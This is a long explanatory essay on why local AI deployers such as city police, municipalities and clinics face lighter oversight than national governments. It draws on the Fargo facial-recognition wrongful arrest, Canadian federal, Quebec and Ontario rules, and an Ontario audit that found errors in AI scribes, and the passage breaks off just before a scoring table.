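# Why less prominent users of AI face weaker oversight than national governments and frontier developers

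## Deployers of AI and the kinds of oversight they face

An AI deployer is an organisation that uses an artificial intelligence system in its own work, whoever built the system. A deployer can be a national tax office, a town police department, a family clinic or a firm that sorts job applications with software. The organisation that builds the system is its developer. The term in European Union law is "provider", which also covers whoever puts the system on the market. Often a vendor packages the developer's product and sells it to the deployer.

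Much of the strictest AI law applies to national government agencies and to frontier developers, the handful of companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. Cities, provinces, local police, clinics and ordinary employers also use AI, often under lighter review and sometimes under none. Several reasons could explain this difference, some more justified than others. Telling them apart requires some understanding of how an AI system comes to affect a person and who can check it along the way.

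### One face match in North Dakota

In July 2025 officers arrested Angela Lipps, a 50-year-old grandmother, outside her home in Tennessee on accusations of bank theft around Fargo, North Dakota, a state she says she had never visited. Much of what follows comes from the complaint in her later lawsuit, as reported in ABC News' *Grandmother falsely accused of bank theft after alleged AI facial recognition match* (2026), so it is largely her side's account.

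A woman had used a fake ID at several Fargo-area banks. An investigator in West Fargo, a separate city with its own police, ran the ID through facial recognition software, which compares a face with stored photographs and returns likely matches. The software returned a social media photo of Lipps as a potential lead. A Fargo detective then asked for an arrest warrant. The complaint alleges that the detective had not investigated properly, and that Lipps differed from the woman on the surveillance footage in build, facial features and tattoos.

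She spent months in a Tennessee jail while authorities there resolved alleged probation violations from an unrelated matter, and reached the Cass County Jail in North Dakota on 30 October. According to the police chronology reported by the broadcaster Prairie Public (2026), Fargo police learned only on 5 December that she was in local custody, her lawyer told them of an alibi on 12 December, and the State's Attorney, a judge and the detective agreed on 23 December to dismiss the charges. Prosecutors can refile them if new evidence appears. She was released on Christmas Eve and says she had lost her home and her car by then.

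Three organizations were involved here, more than the word "deployer" suggests. Clearview AI, a young company that matches faces against billions of pictures it has copied from websites and social media, supplied the software. West Fargo's police bought and ran it, and Fargo's police used the result. In a CNN report carried by KEYT, Fargo's police chief, Dave Zibolski, said that West Fargo had bought a system "that we were not aware of at the executive level", and that he would not have allowed its use. Fargo's police could therefore act on a match from an AI system that their own leaders did not know about.

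### Where someone could have checked

Review can happen before anyone uses a system. An algorithmic impact assessment examines a system's likely effects on people in a structured way. One in West Fargo might have covered who else would receive the matches and what they would have to verify before making an arrest. An AI register or inventory lists the systems a government uses and is often public. Fargo's police chief could have used one to learn what his neighbours had bought. But according to WDAY Radio's *Fargo Police chief announces changes to policy, procedure regarding artificial intelligence*, the Fargo department has no facial recognition equipment and relies on bodies such as the North Dakota State and Local Intelligence Center. Even an honest list of the department's own systems would therefore have left facial recognition out.

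Once a system is running, auditors can check the outcomes of a sample of its uses. A regulator, if one exists and has the powers, can demand documents, impose fines or order the use to stop. A judge sees only one case, after the harm, and only if somebody brings it. Lipps sued for $10 million in September 2026. Electric 94.9's *Fargo Police ask judge to dismiss Elizabethton resident’s $10 million suit* (2026) reported on 2 December that the city had asked the federal court to dismiss the case.

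And then there is the press, which in Fargo seems to have mattered most. In mid-March 2026, with the case already in the news, the police maintained that they had used the right safeguards. A week later, as Ratanpal (2026) reported for MPR News, the chief apologised and admitted mistakes. Prairie Public's *Fargo PD's use of facial recognition technology is now under review* (2026) lists the five requirements of the temporary directive that came with the apology:

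- only the criminal investigation division may use the technology;
- unit commanders must approve each case beforehand;
- only genuine state or federal bodies may run the search;
- no other agency's AI system is allowed;
- the commander tracks every submission.

The Fargo Police Department's *Facial Recognition Technology Use* (2026), a policy dated the next day, adds periodic audits with a monthly review of uses and case outcomes, though these controls do not bind West Fargo. Perhaps the department would have introduced them anyway, but the charges had collapsed in December and the controls came in March, once reporters were asking questions.

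A common safeguard is to have a person check the software's output. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) argues that such rules shift responsibility from agency leaders and vendors to front-line staff, who have little say over how a system is designed or why it is adopted. It cites a wrongful arrest in Detroit, after which the police chief pointed to the discipline of two officers and said "it wasn't facial recognition that failed." Lipps's lawsuit also targets parties near the end of the process, naming the city of Fargo and its detective but not Clearview or West Fargo.

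### Salience, size and risk

Salience is the amount of attention that the press, legislators, watchdogs and researchers pay to an organisation or issue. Political scientists often use the word more narrowly. The commentary *Quiet politics* (2011) quotes the political scientist Pepper Culpepper, who defines an issue's salience as its "importance to the average voter, relative to other political issues".

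A deployer with low salience may still be large or capable of serious harm. A payroll company can handle the wages of millions of people and never make the news. A public body can have a full set of statutory duties and go years without a reporter attending its meetings. A clinic with four doctors may use a tool that drafts notes from their consultations. If the tool writes down the wrong dose and nobody catches it, the patient is as badly hurt as she would be in a famous teaching hospital, though the total harm may be smaller because fewer patients are exposed. Salience can also change quickly. Fargo's use of face matching went from obscure to national news in a few weeks, with no change in the city's size or its legal duties.

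In *Quiet Politics and Business Power*, Culpepper developed a theory of business power by studying the rules on hostile takeovers (buying a company against its managers' wishes) in France, Germany, Japan and the Netherlands. Takeovers can bring layoffs and break old bargains between workers and managers, yet the public rarely pays attention to the rules, and parties and legislatures largely stay away. That leaves the rules to people with expertise and a direct interest. *Quiet Politics and the power of business* quotes the thesis: "business power goes down as political salience goes up". *Quiet Politics in Tumultuous Times* (Culpepper, 2021) stresses that voters can discipline governments on only a few issues at a time because public attention is finite. Groups with little money can still win, but mostly by drawing media coverage to their issue.

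The managers in Culpepper's account wanted particular rules and worked to get them. Vendors and police associations may well do the same with AI. In the Fargo case, though, one department bought a tool and another used its output, which inattention explains well enough without any lobbying.

### Patrols and alarms

The classic paper *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984) argues that inattention is not necessarily negligence. It responds to the complaint that the US Congress hardly watches federal agencies by distinguishing two kinds of oversight. In patrol oversight, legislators routinely inspect agencies by reading documents, commissioning studies and holding hearings. In alarm oversight, they give citizens and interest groups the means to watch agencies on their behalf, and step in when somebody complains. *Introduction to the American Political Process* (Magazinnik,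 2020), a set of MIT lecture notes, lists these means: access to information, standing to challenge decisions in court, and help in acting collectively.

McCubbins and Schwartz argued that legislators prefer "fire alarms", or relying on others to complain, because other people bear the cost of monitoring and the complaints concern what constituents care about. They concluded that the bureaucracy was highly accountable after all. Someone could use almost the same argument to defend leaving small deployers of AI alone until something goes wrong.

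This oversight, however, depends on people knowing there is something to complain about. Being jailed made the harm obvious to Lipps. But a job applicant whom a program ranked fortieth out of fifty gets the same rejection as other unsuccessful applicants, and has no reason to suspect that a program was involved. Bawn (1994), in *Bureaucratic Accountability for Regulatory Decisions*, distinguishes organised interests, which already have the expertise to see what an agency's proposal would do, from unorganised ones, which must spend effort to find out. Police unions and hospital associations are organised interests, while most patients and suspects are unorganised.

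Oversight that relies on people raising alarms also tends to miss errors that benefit them. *Fire Alarms and Democratic Accountability* (Cameron and Gordon 2021) compares these people to students, who complain about an unexpectedly low grade but never about an unexpectedly high one. Complaints will likewise reveal some cases where software wrongly refuses benefits, but none where it wrongly grants them. The paper is mainly about elections, and finds that a challenger's warning informs voters well only if they can verify it with almost no effort, which is why it stresses trusted media and investigative reporting. Someone who only suspects that an algorithm treated her badly would struggle to offer evidence that is so easy to verify.

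### What happened when local newspapers closed

There is good evidence, from outside AI, that it matters whether anyone local is watching. Gao, Lee and Murphy (2020), in *Financing dies in darkness*, combined records of US daily newspapers from 1996 to 2015 with data on municipal bonds, the debt that local governments sell to investors. They identified 204 closures in counties that had at most three papers beforehand. ("Closure" is a generous term here, since it includes mergers and papers that cut back to fewer than four days a week.)

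Starting three years after a newspaper closure, new bonds in the county had yields 5.5 basis points (0.055 percentage points) higher. For bonds that depend on the income of a specific project, yields rose by 10.6 basis points. Gao and colleagues estimate that ten basis points cost about $650,000 on an average issue of $65 million, so an increase of 5.5 basis points would cost roughly $360,000.

Economic decline could both close a town's newspaper and weaken its credit, so Gao and colleagues used three tests to separate the effect of closures from that of decline. First, they compared each closure county with a neighbour of similar population that still had a newspaper, and found a yield gap of 7.3 basis points. Second, they found that a closure raised yields by 10.3 basis points in counties with few papers but had no significant effect in counties with many. Third, they used the spread of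 Craigslist, a classified-advertising site that took revenue from newspapers without directly affecting bond yields. Its arrival raised the probability of a closure by about ten percentage points, and the closures it caused raised yields by four to six basis points. None of these tests is conclusive alone, but their results roughly agree.

Government's share of the county wage bill also rose by 1.3 percentage points, or about $1.4 million in the median county, and the deficit grew by about $53 per resident. The effect was not significantly different in states with high internet use, so online news does not seem to have made up for the missing coverage, at least in those years.

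Rebuild Local News' *Local News Shortage Leads to $1.1 Billion in Extra Borrowing Costs* has since scaled Gao and colleagues' result up to the whole country, using the share of people who live in areas without local news. The national figure is less certain because Gao and colleagues excluded counties that had no daily paper at any time in the period, and those counties may behave differently. Bond yields are also limited evidence about oversight of algorithms, since a reporter who reads the city budget every year may never read a police software contract.

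### Why oversight might be lighter, and whether it should be

A city's face matching or a clinic's note-taking software may get less scrutiny than a ministry's system for several reasons. The law may not reach the deployer. A national government can instruct its own departments, but in a federation it often cannot instruct a province, let alone the province's cities. The law may also cover that kind of organisation but exempt this one through a threshold or definition, for example because it has too few employees or its tool only "assists" a decision. Such exemptions are easier to claim when deployers judge for themselves whether their systems fall under the rule. Where the rule does apply, the overseer may lack the staff, money or legal power to enforce it. Even when everything is in order on paper, people may not notice enough to complain, so the overseer is never alerted.

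These four explanations call for different remedies. Redrafting a definition does nothing for a city that the statute does not cover, and a larger budget does little for a regulator that waits for complaints from people who do not know a system exists. Several explanations can also apply to the same case. If Culpepper is right, low salience could cause narrow laws and small budgets as well as public silence, since few legislators lose votes over any of them.

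Lighter rules for small deployers may also be proportionate. A full impact assessment may take a six-person clinic nearly as much work as it takes a ministry, for a tiny fraction of the people affected, and the clinic would probably give up a useful tool or fill in the form without thinking. Supporters of this view would regulate the few large developers whose products everybody uses and leave the rest to ordinary law on negligence, discrimination and police misconduct. This is a reasonable position, but it has a weakness. In Fargo, much of what went wrong happened after the software had returned its match, where no developer could see it. How much that matters depends on how often such things happen, and there is a gap in the evidence on that question.

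### The cases nobody caught

Bell, California, a poor suburb of Los Angeles with about 37,000 people, lost its local newspaper in the late 1990s. By 2010 its town manager was earning $787,637 a year. Gao and colleagues rightly retell the story as a warning about unwatched governments. But it is known only because the *Los Angeles Times* eventually sent reporters, and similar abuses in a town that no reporters visited would remain unknown.

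The number of publicly known AI failures depends partly on how closely deployers are watched. Suppose 100 deployers are closely watched and another 100, such as jails and clinics, are rarely watched, and each group has ten serious failures. If outsiders discover half the failures in the first group and one in ten in the second, the public record shows five failures against one, and the rarely watched group looks five times safer than the other. Exposés can also make deployers look worse than they are, because reporters look for the most shocking case, which may be unusual. A count of scandals can't establish a failure rate without the number of times the systems were used.

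Audits and surveys that cover a whole group, or a random sample of one, deserve more weight than any single exposé because they can find failures that produced no complaint. They can also find that most deployers are doing fine, which a newspaper is unlikely to report. But they need a good list to start from. An auditor working from a list of departments that own facial recognition software would have visited West Fargo but missed Fargo.

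## Canada's federal directive and the governments it does not bind

Canada's federal government has two checks that might have helped in Fargo, a compulsory impact assessment and a public list of its AI systems, but neither covers Canadian cities.

The assessment is part of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making, a set of instructions from the Treasury Board, the cabinet committee that manages the federal public service. The directive took effect in April 2019, and departments had a year to comply. The government has revised it several times since, most recently after a fourth review that began in 2024.

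### Which decisions the directive covers

The directive applies when a department uses software to make or help make an administrative decision. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* defines this as any decision that could affect somebody's legal rights, privileges or interests. Examples include assessing a benefit application, admitting someone to Canada and opening an investigation into a person's conduct.

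The directive covers software that gives an officer a score, summary or recommendation while she is deciding, even if she then makes up her own mind. Hand-written rules count as well as AI if they replace or assist human judgment. The directive leaves out software that involves no judgment, such as a form that rejects anyone under 18 because a regulation sets that age. It also leaves out spam filters and chatbots that only point people to a web page.

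Under this wide definition, a department that filters job applicants with an AI résumé screener is not exempt from the directive just because a manager makes the final choice.

### How a questionnaire becomes a level

A department must complete an algorithmic impact assessment at the start of the design phase, and again before the system goes live. According to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, the questionnaire has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points. Data accounts for 55 of those points and the effects on people for 52. The remaining 62 cover the project, the system, the algorithm and the type of decision.

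Another 41 questions, worth up to 77 points, cover mitigation: whom the department consulted, whether the system keeps an audit trail, how a client can appeal, and so on. These points do not cancel risk points one for one. If a department earns at least 80% of them, it takes 15% off its risk score. Below 80% it takes off nothing. Writing R for the risk score and M for the mitigation score:

- if M is at least 61.6 (80% of 77), the current score is 0.85 × R;
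- if M is lower, the current score is simply R.

The current score, as a percentage of 169, determines the level. In an assessment that the Government of Canada published under an older version of the tool, the deduction reduced a risk score of 54 to a current score of 46, which put the system at Level II.

The table below combines the current score bands with the main requirements in the 2023 text of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. Under the current guidance, peer review is still stricter and human involvement greater at higher impact levels.

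| Level | Score | Peer review | Staff training | Final decision | Special approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0–25% | None | None | Software may decide alone | None |
| II | 26–50% | Required | Documentation | Software may decide alone | None |
| III | 51–75% | Required | Documentation and courses | A human | Head of the department |
| IV | 76–100% | Required | Recurring courses, with proof of completion | A human | Treasury Board |

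At Level II and above, the department must also tell people in plain language that software is involved. Its duties at every level include consulting lawyers, testing for bias, monitoring outcomes and publishing the assessment.

### One housing program, two governments

Suppose a federal department buys a program that ranks applicants for housing aid, and officers consider them in that order. The directive applies because the ranking is a score about a client. The department fills in the questionnaire and gets these invented scores: 12 points for the project, 8 for the system, 9 for the algorithm, 6 for the type of decision, 33 for the effects on people and 24 for the data. The total is 92 out of 169, or 54%, which is Level III.

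If the team has 61 mitigation points, just under 80%, the score stays at 92. With 62 points it qualifies for the deduction, the score drops to 78.2, or 46%, and the system moves from Level III to Level II. Level II does not have the Level III requirements that a human make the final decision on each applicant and that the head of the department approve the system.

It is odd that good paperwork can remove the requirement for a human decision-maker, though the deduction does give departments a reason to take precautions early. The deduction can never lower a system by more than one level, and it moves a system from Level III to Level II only if the risk score is between about 87 and 99.

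The treatment of missing information is harder to defend. When a team does not know the answer to a question, the Secretariat instructs it to pick the option with the lowest score. This is cautious for mitigation questions, because the department gets no credit for a safeguard it cannot confirm, but it can understate the risk when applied to risk questions. If the vendor will not explain how it built the program, and the unanswered questions would have added eight points, the housing system scores 84 instead of 92. That is just under 50%, so the system drops to Level II without any mitigation.

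Suppose that a city's housing office buys the same program. The directive does not require the city to fill in a questionnaire, find a reviewer, tell applicants about the software or publish anything. The city could do all this voluntarily, and the Secretariat offers the questionnaire to anyone under an open licence. The city must still obey privacy and human rights law and treat applicants fairly. But an applicant whom the program wrongly puts at the bottom of the list is less likely to find out why than in the federal case.

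### Why the directive stops where it does

The Treasury Board manages federal institutions, and the directive covers about 97 of them, all listed in the Financial Administration Act. Canada's constitution gives the provinces the power to make laws about municipal institutions, so a city answers to its province. The federal government could perhaps attach conditions to the money it gives cities for housing, but the directive doesn't do this. The directive also doesn't bind municipal police, including the Edmonton force, which has tried facial recognition on body cameras.

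Even inside the federal government, the directive is an internal instruction that Parliament did not vote on. For a related directive on digital services, the Treasury Board (2025) has delegated the power to issue, amend and rescind the rules to its President, a single minister. Mabkhout argues in the law journal *Lex Electronica* that such directives are not truly binding in law. A deputy minister who ignores one may have to answer to the Treasury Board, but it is less clear what a refused applicant could do about it.

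The directive also leaves out some prominent federal bodies. The Canada Revenue Agency is exempt because of the statute that created it. The Canadian Armed Forces fall outside the legal definition of a department, although the Department of National Defence falls inside it. National security systems are exempt, though departments are asked to follow as many of the rules as they safely can. Systems from before April 2020 are also exempt unless a department has significantly changed them. The 2023 text exempts the watchdogs that report to Parliament, including the Auditor General and the Privacy Commissioner.

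The tax agency's exemption does not fit a simple account in which less prominent bodies face weaker oversight. Few government bodies are better known or handle more people's money, yet the agency, like a town with 5,000 residents, has no duties under the directive.

### Who checks the departments

Departments score themselves, so someone else should presumably check their work. During the fourth review, officials proposed that a senior official in each department sign a report confirming compliance, and that the Secretariat publish a yearly summary of these reports. The government rejected both ideas, according to the consultation results in the Government of Canada's *Quatrième examen de la Directive sur la prise de décision automatisée* (2025). The Secretariat objected that Canada's Chief Information Officer has no power to monitor compliance, which is the job of each department's head.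 Participants in the consultation agreed that accountability needed strengthening, but some doubted that a published summary would achieve it.

The Secretariat's page on the assessment tool, dated May 2026, nevertheless gives the Chief Information Officer's team the task of "overseeing departmental compliance". The wording may be loose, or the role may have changed since the review. If the earlier account still holds, the team can advise a department that skips its assessment but has no power to monitor it.

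Some participants asked for an independent regulator. The government made no change and left the idea for a later, broader policy update. Of the 50 institutions that commented, 29 were part of the federal government, which the directive regulates.

The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), a consultation draft from the review, would require departments to record complaints, unexpected effects and the occasions when staff overrode the software, then use those records to fix problems. The override records would be especially useful because they can reveal errors that no client noticed. The draft would also delete the duty to release custom source code and the section on the consequences of non-compliance.

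The remaining oversight is mostly alarm oversight, in which departments publish their assessments and journalists, researchers or unhappy clients may read them and object. This is an advantage over a city that publishes nothing, but it depends on outsiders reading the assessments.

### What the federal register shows

On 28 November 2025, Canada's federal government launched a public register of over 400 AI systems from 42 institutions, ranging from early experiments to tools in daily use (Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, *Canada launches first register of AI uses in federal government*, 2025). The register leaves out AI inside low-risk commercial products, such as spell checkers.

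In *Bureaucratic Silences*, Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026) studied all 409 entries. They tallied the structured fields, which include who built each system and whether it uses personal information. They also coded the written descriptions using an existing framework for public-sector algorithms, which covers the software, the surrounding bureaucracy and the discretion left to staff. One researcher did the initial coding and the team settled disagreements by discussion.

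About 44% of the systems were in development and 39% in production. Departments had built 43% themselves and bought 38% from vendors, with Microsoft named in 46 entries. About 21% of the systems used personal information, while the entries for 24% did not specify data practices. Das and colleagues classed 86% of the systems as internal tools. They found that entries rarely explained how staff learn to use a system or recognise its failures, and that many described error-prone tasks without mentioning uncertainty. In their view, the register presents AI as "reliable tooling" instead of as decisions that people can contest.

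The counts are more reliable than the interpretation, since the team did not measure how often two coders would independently agree. The team also studied descriptions of the systems rather than their use, so a system with a poor entry may still have well-trained users. But a reader of the register cannot tell whether it does, and that is a fair criticism of a document meant to inform the public.

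It is also hard to say which systems count as "internal." One registered system identifies Employment Insurance claims where a recalculation would change nothing, so that officers can do other work. Only staff use it, yet a mistake could cost a claimant money. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for the system, from an older version of the assessment tool, give it a score of 30 and Level I, with no peer review or notice required. Officers do the recalculation if a claimant asks about her file, and a separate branch reviews certain contentious issues. But a claimant who does not know her claim was not recalculated has little reason to ask.

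The launch announcement does not include the number of registered systems with a published impact assessment. Dividing the number of published assessments by the 409 registered systems would understate compliance. Only about 160 systems (39%) were in production, and the directive requires a published assessment only for those that help make decisions about clients. Some of the systems in production are older than the directive or belong to exempt bodies. (The register includes a fraud-detection system at the Canada Revenue Agency.) Measuring compliance properly would require checking whether the directive covers each system in production and, if so, whether its assessment has been published.

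The register may also be incomplete. Das and colleagues note that the federal government has over 200 departments and agencies, and only 42 appear in the register. Even if the directive covered all 42, about 55 other institutions under it would have no entry. Some may have no AI to report, but readers can't tell that from a missing entry.

### Cities on their own

The best recent account of AI governance in Canadian cities is *Building AI Governance in Municipalities from the Ground Up* (Sieber, Brandusescu and van Geuns, 2026). It draws on a network of municipal staff, academics and non-profit groups who meet monthly to discuss AI projects. Members have presented 50 projects so far, and Sieber co-hosts the meetings. Cities that present projects are probably more careful, or at least more interested, than those that do not, so the account may make Canadian cities look more careful than they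 are.

Sieber and colleagues found that cities rely heavily on outsiders to build their AI: software vendors, consultants, universities, student interns and large technology companies. This gives cities tools they could not afford to develop but weakens their control. Municipal contracts often lack clauses on algorithmic transparency or ethical evaluation, which limits what the city can examine later. By contrast, the 2023 text of the federal directive requires a department that licenses proprietary software to keep the right to access and test it, and to let outside auditors do so. A small city may struggle to get those terms from a large supplier, even if it asks for them.

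Sieber and colleagues also found that federal and provincial policy has had little influence on municipal practice. Cities such as Toronto and Burnaby, and the smaller town of Innisfil, work mainly from their own procurement and privacy rules or borrow from abroad. Ontario has had a statute on public-sector AI since 2024, but its effect on cities was still uncertain when they wrote. They describe municipal AI governance as more extensive and sophisticated than the federal kind, but their definition of governance includes sharing knowledge and building communities. Cities may well be good at these activities, but neither gives an outsider the right to inspect anything.

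In 2020 London, Ontario, developed a model to predict which people were at risk of chronic homelessness. The city took more care than any law seems to have required. It chose methods that show which data most influenced a prediction, worked to reduce the number of at-risk people the model missed, published the code and drafted a governance policy with its privacy officers. City staff believed these steps increased public trust, but they collected no formal feedback from the public.

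Sieber and colleagues report that when one employee then left, both the technical maintenance and the governance oversight of the model faltered, because the project had depended on that single internal champion. They do not report that the model harmed anyone, but the episode shows that voluntary oversight can falter without bad intentions. When an official leaves a federal department, the directive still requires her successor to keep the assessment up to date. London had no comparable outside rule requiring anyone to take over the work.

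Toronto has tried to make its safeguards more permanent. In 2025 it drafted an AI policy and began developing what would be Canada's first municipal algorithmic impact assessment, drawing on ideas from San José, California. Critics said the policy needed clearer guidance on equity and public accountability. As Canada's largest city, Toronto has the staff to compare other cities' policies and write its own, but most municipalities do not. Adopting Toronto's assessment form would be less work for them than creating one, though they would still need staff with time to complete it.

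### What a province can do

A province can regulate its cities' use of automated decisions, as Quebec does. Its access-to-information and privacy statute applies to public bodies, expressly including municipal bodies, schools and health institutions. Since September 2023, section 65.2 has covered decisions that a public body bases "exclusively" on automated processing of personal information. The body must tell the person that the decision was automated by the time it informs her of the decision. If she asks, it must tell her what information it used and the main factors behind the decision. It must also let her present her case to an employee who can review the decision.

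Quebec's rule is stronger than the federal directive in that these rights are statutory and a provincial regulator, the Commission d'accès à l'information, oversees the law. But the word "exclusively" makes it much narrower. If a city's software ranks housing applicants and an official approves each award, the software has not decided alone, so section 65.2 probably does not apply, whereas the federal directive would cover the same arrangement.

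Quebec's rule applies more widely than the federal one but uses a narrower definition. Since 2022, Laval, a large city next to Montreal, has used a virtual agent on a phone line that receives nearly 200,000 inquiries a year. Neither rule would do much to constrain it, because answering simple questions and directing other calls does not usually involve a decision about anyone. A wrong answer about a deadline could still harm a caller.

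Quebec also requires public bodies to assess the privacy effects of new information systems that handle personal information. A city must therefore consider privacy in advance, but the assessment may not cover whether a ranking is accurate.

### The lapsed federal bill and its partial successor

Parliament has more scope to regulate private business than to regulate cities, and in 2022 the government tried to regulate AI in the private sector through the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act. The act was part of Bill C-27, which also contained a new privacy law. The bill lapsed in early 2025, before that year's federal election. Sieber and colleagues describe a later shift under Prime Minister Mark Carney from binding law towards guidelines and voluntary codes.

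The AI act has no direct successor. On 15 June 2026 the Government of Canada (2026) introduced Bill C-36, a privacy bill. Fasken's *Bill C-36* (2026) notes that it is the third attempt in six years to replace the private-sector privacy law. Chambers' *Doing Business In* (2026) describes the omission of AI legislation as deliberate. According to DLA Piper's *Canada tables Bill C-36* (2026), the national AI strategy that preceded the bill had instead promised targeted laws on AI risks.

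Bill C-36 contains one important rule on automated decisions. According to WeirFoulds' *Bill C-36 and the Future of Canada's Federal Private-Sector Privacy Law*, an organisation would have to explain predictions, recommendations or decisions that could have "a legal or similarly significant effect" on a person. The rule is wider than Quebec's section 65.2 because it covers recommendations. Gowling WLG's *Bill C-36 timeline of developments* (2026) records that the bill would also create a new regulator, the Digital Safety and Data Protection Commission of Canada. The bill would allow substantial financial penalties as well.

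As introduced, Bill C-36 covers personal information that organisations handle in the course of commercial activities, along with some information about employees, according to Hicks Morley's *Canada Tables Bill C-36, the Protecting Privacy and Consumer Data Act* (2026). A city deciding who gets housing aid is not normally engaged in commerce, so the bill probably would not cover it. The existing law covers employees and job applicants only at federally regulated employers, such as banks and airlines, and the bill appears to do the same. If so, the bill would not require a shop that sorts job applications with software to give applicants an explanation, while a federal department using the same software would have to publish an impact assessment.

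## Ontario's AI statute and the note-taking tools its doctors use

Ontario can regulate AI in the province's cities, hospitals and school boards, which Canada's federal directive cannot do. Its legislature passed a statute for this in November 2024, but most of two years after it came into force, the statute still seems to impose no AI duties on anybody.

### A statute waiting for regulations

The Government of Ontario's *Enhancing Digital Security and Trust Act, 2024* (2024) covers "public sector entities", including ministries, provincial agencies, municipalities, police boards, hospitals, universities, school boards and children's aid societies. It also defines the use of AI broadly, so that it includes a city clerk pasting a letter into a free chatbot as well as one using software the city bought.

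The statute's AI duties, in sections 5 and 6, require an organisation to tell the public how it uses AI, set up an accountability framework, manage the risks, avoid prohibited uses and, in some cases, have a person oversee the system. But these duties apply only to organisations that a regulation names, and only in circumstances that a regulation describes. The city housing office that ranks applicants with software would have no duty under section 5 until the provincial cabinet named municipalities, described a circumstance that includes ranking applicants, and set out what a city must disclose or assess.

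The minister has a quicker option for cyber security, which is to send a public body a binding directive. The Act doesn't provide this option for AI.

Even with regulations in place, the Act would give the housing applicant little recourse against the city. A breach does not make a decision invalid, the Act creates no duty of care she could sue over, and it sets no fines.

On 23 March 2026 the province filed its first two regulations under the Act, and both have been in force since 1 July. Neither regulates AI, according to Hicks Morley's *New Public Sector Cybersecurity Governance & Student Digital Information Transparency Obligations* (2026). Under the new rules, as described in the Government of Ontario's guide *Enhancing Digital Security and Trust Act*, hospitals, colleges, universities, school boards and children's aid societies must assess their cyber security every two years and report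 critical incidents within 72 hours. School boards must also tell parents, or older students themselves, when they share a student's personal information with an outside software application. A parent might learn from such a notice that the school uses an AI tutoring program, but only because the program receives her child's data. Neither regulation mentions municipalities.

No AI regulation seems to have followed. In *Using AI to better serve people in Ontario*, the provincial government promises further consultation on "potential requirements for the broader public sector". The OECD's September policy database entry, *Enhancing Digital Security and Trust Act, 2024* (2026), still described the Act's expected benefits as conditional on the approval of regulations. On 30 November the province published an industrial strategy for AI, with targets for jobs, firms and data centres. According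 to the Canadian Shield Institute's *Ontario AI Industrial Strategy* (2026), the strategy offers frameworks for public trust, some of them still to come, instead of AI-specific legislation.

One argument for writing the law this way is that AI changes quickly, and a cabinet can amend a regulation more easily than a legislature can amend a statute. Christopher Parsons, research director for the province's privacy commissioner, called the Act "highly laudable" at a conference in April. But Urosevic (2026), in *Ontario’s AI Law is an ‘empty shell’, privacy watchdog warns*, reported that he also called it "no more than an empty shell", because the protections would all have to come from regulations or standards that did not exist.

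### Binding rules for ministries and advice for the rest

The Government of Ontario's *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Directive*, which took effect on 1 December 2024, binds every ministry and provincial agency. A ministry that wants to use AI must record what problem it is trying to solve and whether AI is justified, rate the risks, apply proportionate controls and keep the assessment current. It must also report its AI uses and their risks every year and help publish a list of those uses.

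If a ministry uses AI to help decide something about a member of the public, such as whether she qualifies for a benefit, it must say so publicly and give people a way to ask about it. The Directive creates no new right of appeal. The Management Board of Cabinet, a cabinet committee, must approve any exemptions.

The Directive does not cover cities, hospitals or school boards. In January 2026 the province's privacy commissioner and its human rights commission tried to fill some of the gap with six joint principles. Global News reported that the commissioners called their guidance "urgent and pressing" because the government's AI regulations were still in progress.

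The Ontario Human Rights Commission's *Principles for the Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence* is stricter than the Directive in some respects. Under the principles, for example, an AI system should meet independent testing standards before an institution uses it, and an outside body with enforcement powers should be able to order corrections. No such body enforces the principles themselves, which institutions are only "strongly encouraged" to adopt.

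The joint principles may still have some force. Lerners' *AI Governance Reimagined* notes that the two commissions will use them when assessing an organisation's AI under existing privacy and human rights law. Law scholar Teresa Scassa's *Ontario's Information & Privacy and Human Rights Commissioners issue joint Principles* lists earlier investigations by the privacy commissioner's office into AI exam monitoring, AI note-taking tools and campus vending machines that detected faces. Some local bodies are also drawing on the rules voluntarily. The Hamilton Police Service Board's AI policy refers to both the principles and the Directive, although the Directive does not bind the board.

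Most family doctors are even less likely to be covered by the Act, because they typically work in private practices, which its definition of a public sector entity does not mention. If the cabinet issued AI regulations, they could cover hospitals but probably not these practices. Health privacy law and doctors' ordinary duties to their patients apply in both settings.

### Two simulated visits

An AI scribe records the conversation between a clinician and a patient, transcribes it and drafts a structured note for the medical record. The tool appeals to doctors because they spend a great deal of time on these notes.

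Ontario's Ministry of Health started a program to spread AI scribes across the health sector and paid for part of it. Supply Ontario, the province's purchasing agency, drew up a list of approved vendors that opened in April 2025. In principle this is a good way to help small deployers, because a clinic with four doctors cannot test twenty products or read twenty security reports, but a central agency can do that work once for every clinic. The program also resembles what people propose when they argue that governments should check the product and leave the small user alone.

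The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026), published in May, examined how well the agency did this work. Bidders that declared they met certain requirements, including on security and the completeness of their scribes' notes, moved on to a scored stage that included an accuracy test. For this test, Supply Ontario sent every bidder the same two recordings of simulated visits to run through its scribe. Medical professionals from two provincial health bodies then compared the notes with the recordings.

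All 20 vendors that won approval had produced at least one kind of error:

- 9 fabricated content, such as a referral for therapy, an order for blood tests or the finding "no masses found", when nobody in the recording had mentioned it;
- 12 recorded a different drug from the one the doctor prescribed;
- 17 missed key details about the patient's mental health in at least one of the two tests, and 6 of them did so in both.

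These are counts of vendors, not the share of notes with errors. Assuming one note per recording, the 20 vendors submitted 40 notes. The mental-health omissions would then have affected 23 notes, or 58% (11 vendors had one faulty note and 6 had two). The wrong drug would have appeared in between 12 and 24 notes (30% to 60%).

Even these rates are weak evidence of how the tools perform in ordinary practice. The test used only two recordings, and every vendor got the same two, so one mumbled drug name could have caused errors in a dozen scribes' notes. The test also didn't compare these notes with ones doctors write by hand, which contain mistakes too. The products have presumably improved since 2025.

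On the other hand, the test was easier to pass than a real visit in at least one respect. Vendors generated their notes offline and unobserved. They signed a statement that they had not edited the notes, but they could have run a recording several times and submitted the best result. Given that opportunity, it is a bad result that 12 of the 20 vendors submitted notes with a wrong drug.

### How the points worked

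Evaluators noticed the errors and wrote them down. The vendors passed anyway, because accuracy hardly counted. The auditors published the maximum score for each criterion and the average among the 20 approved vendors:

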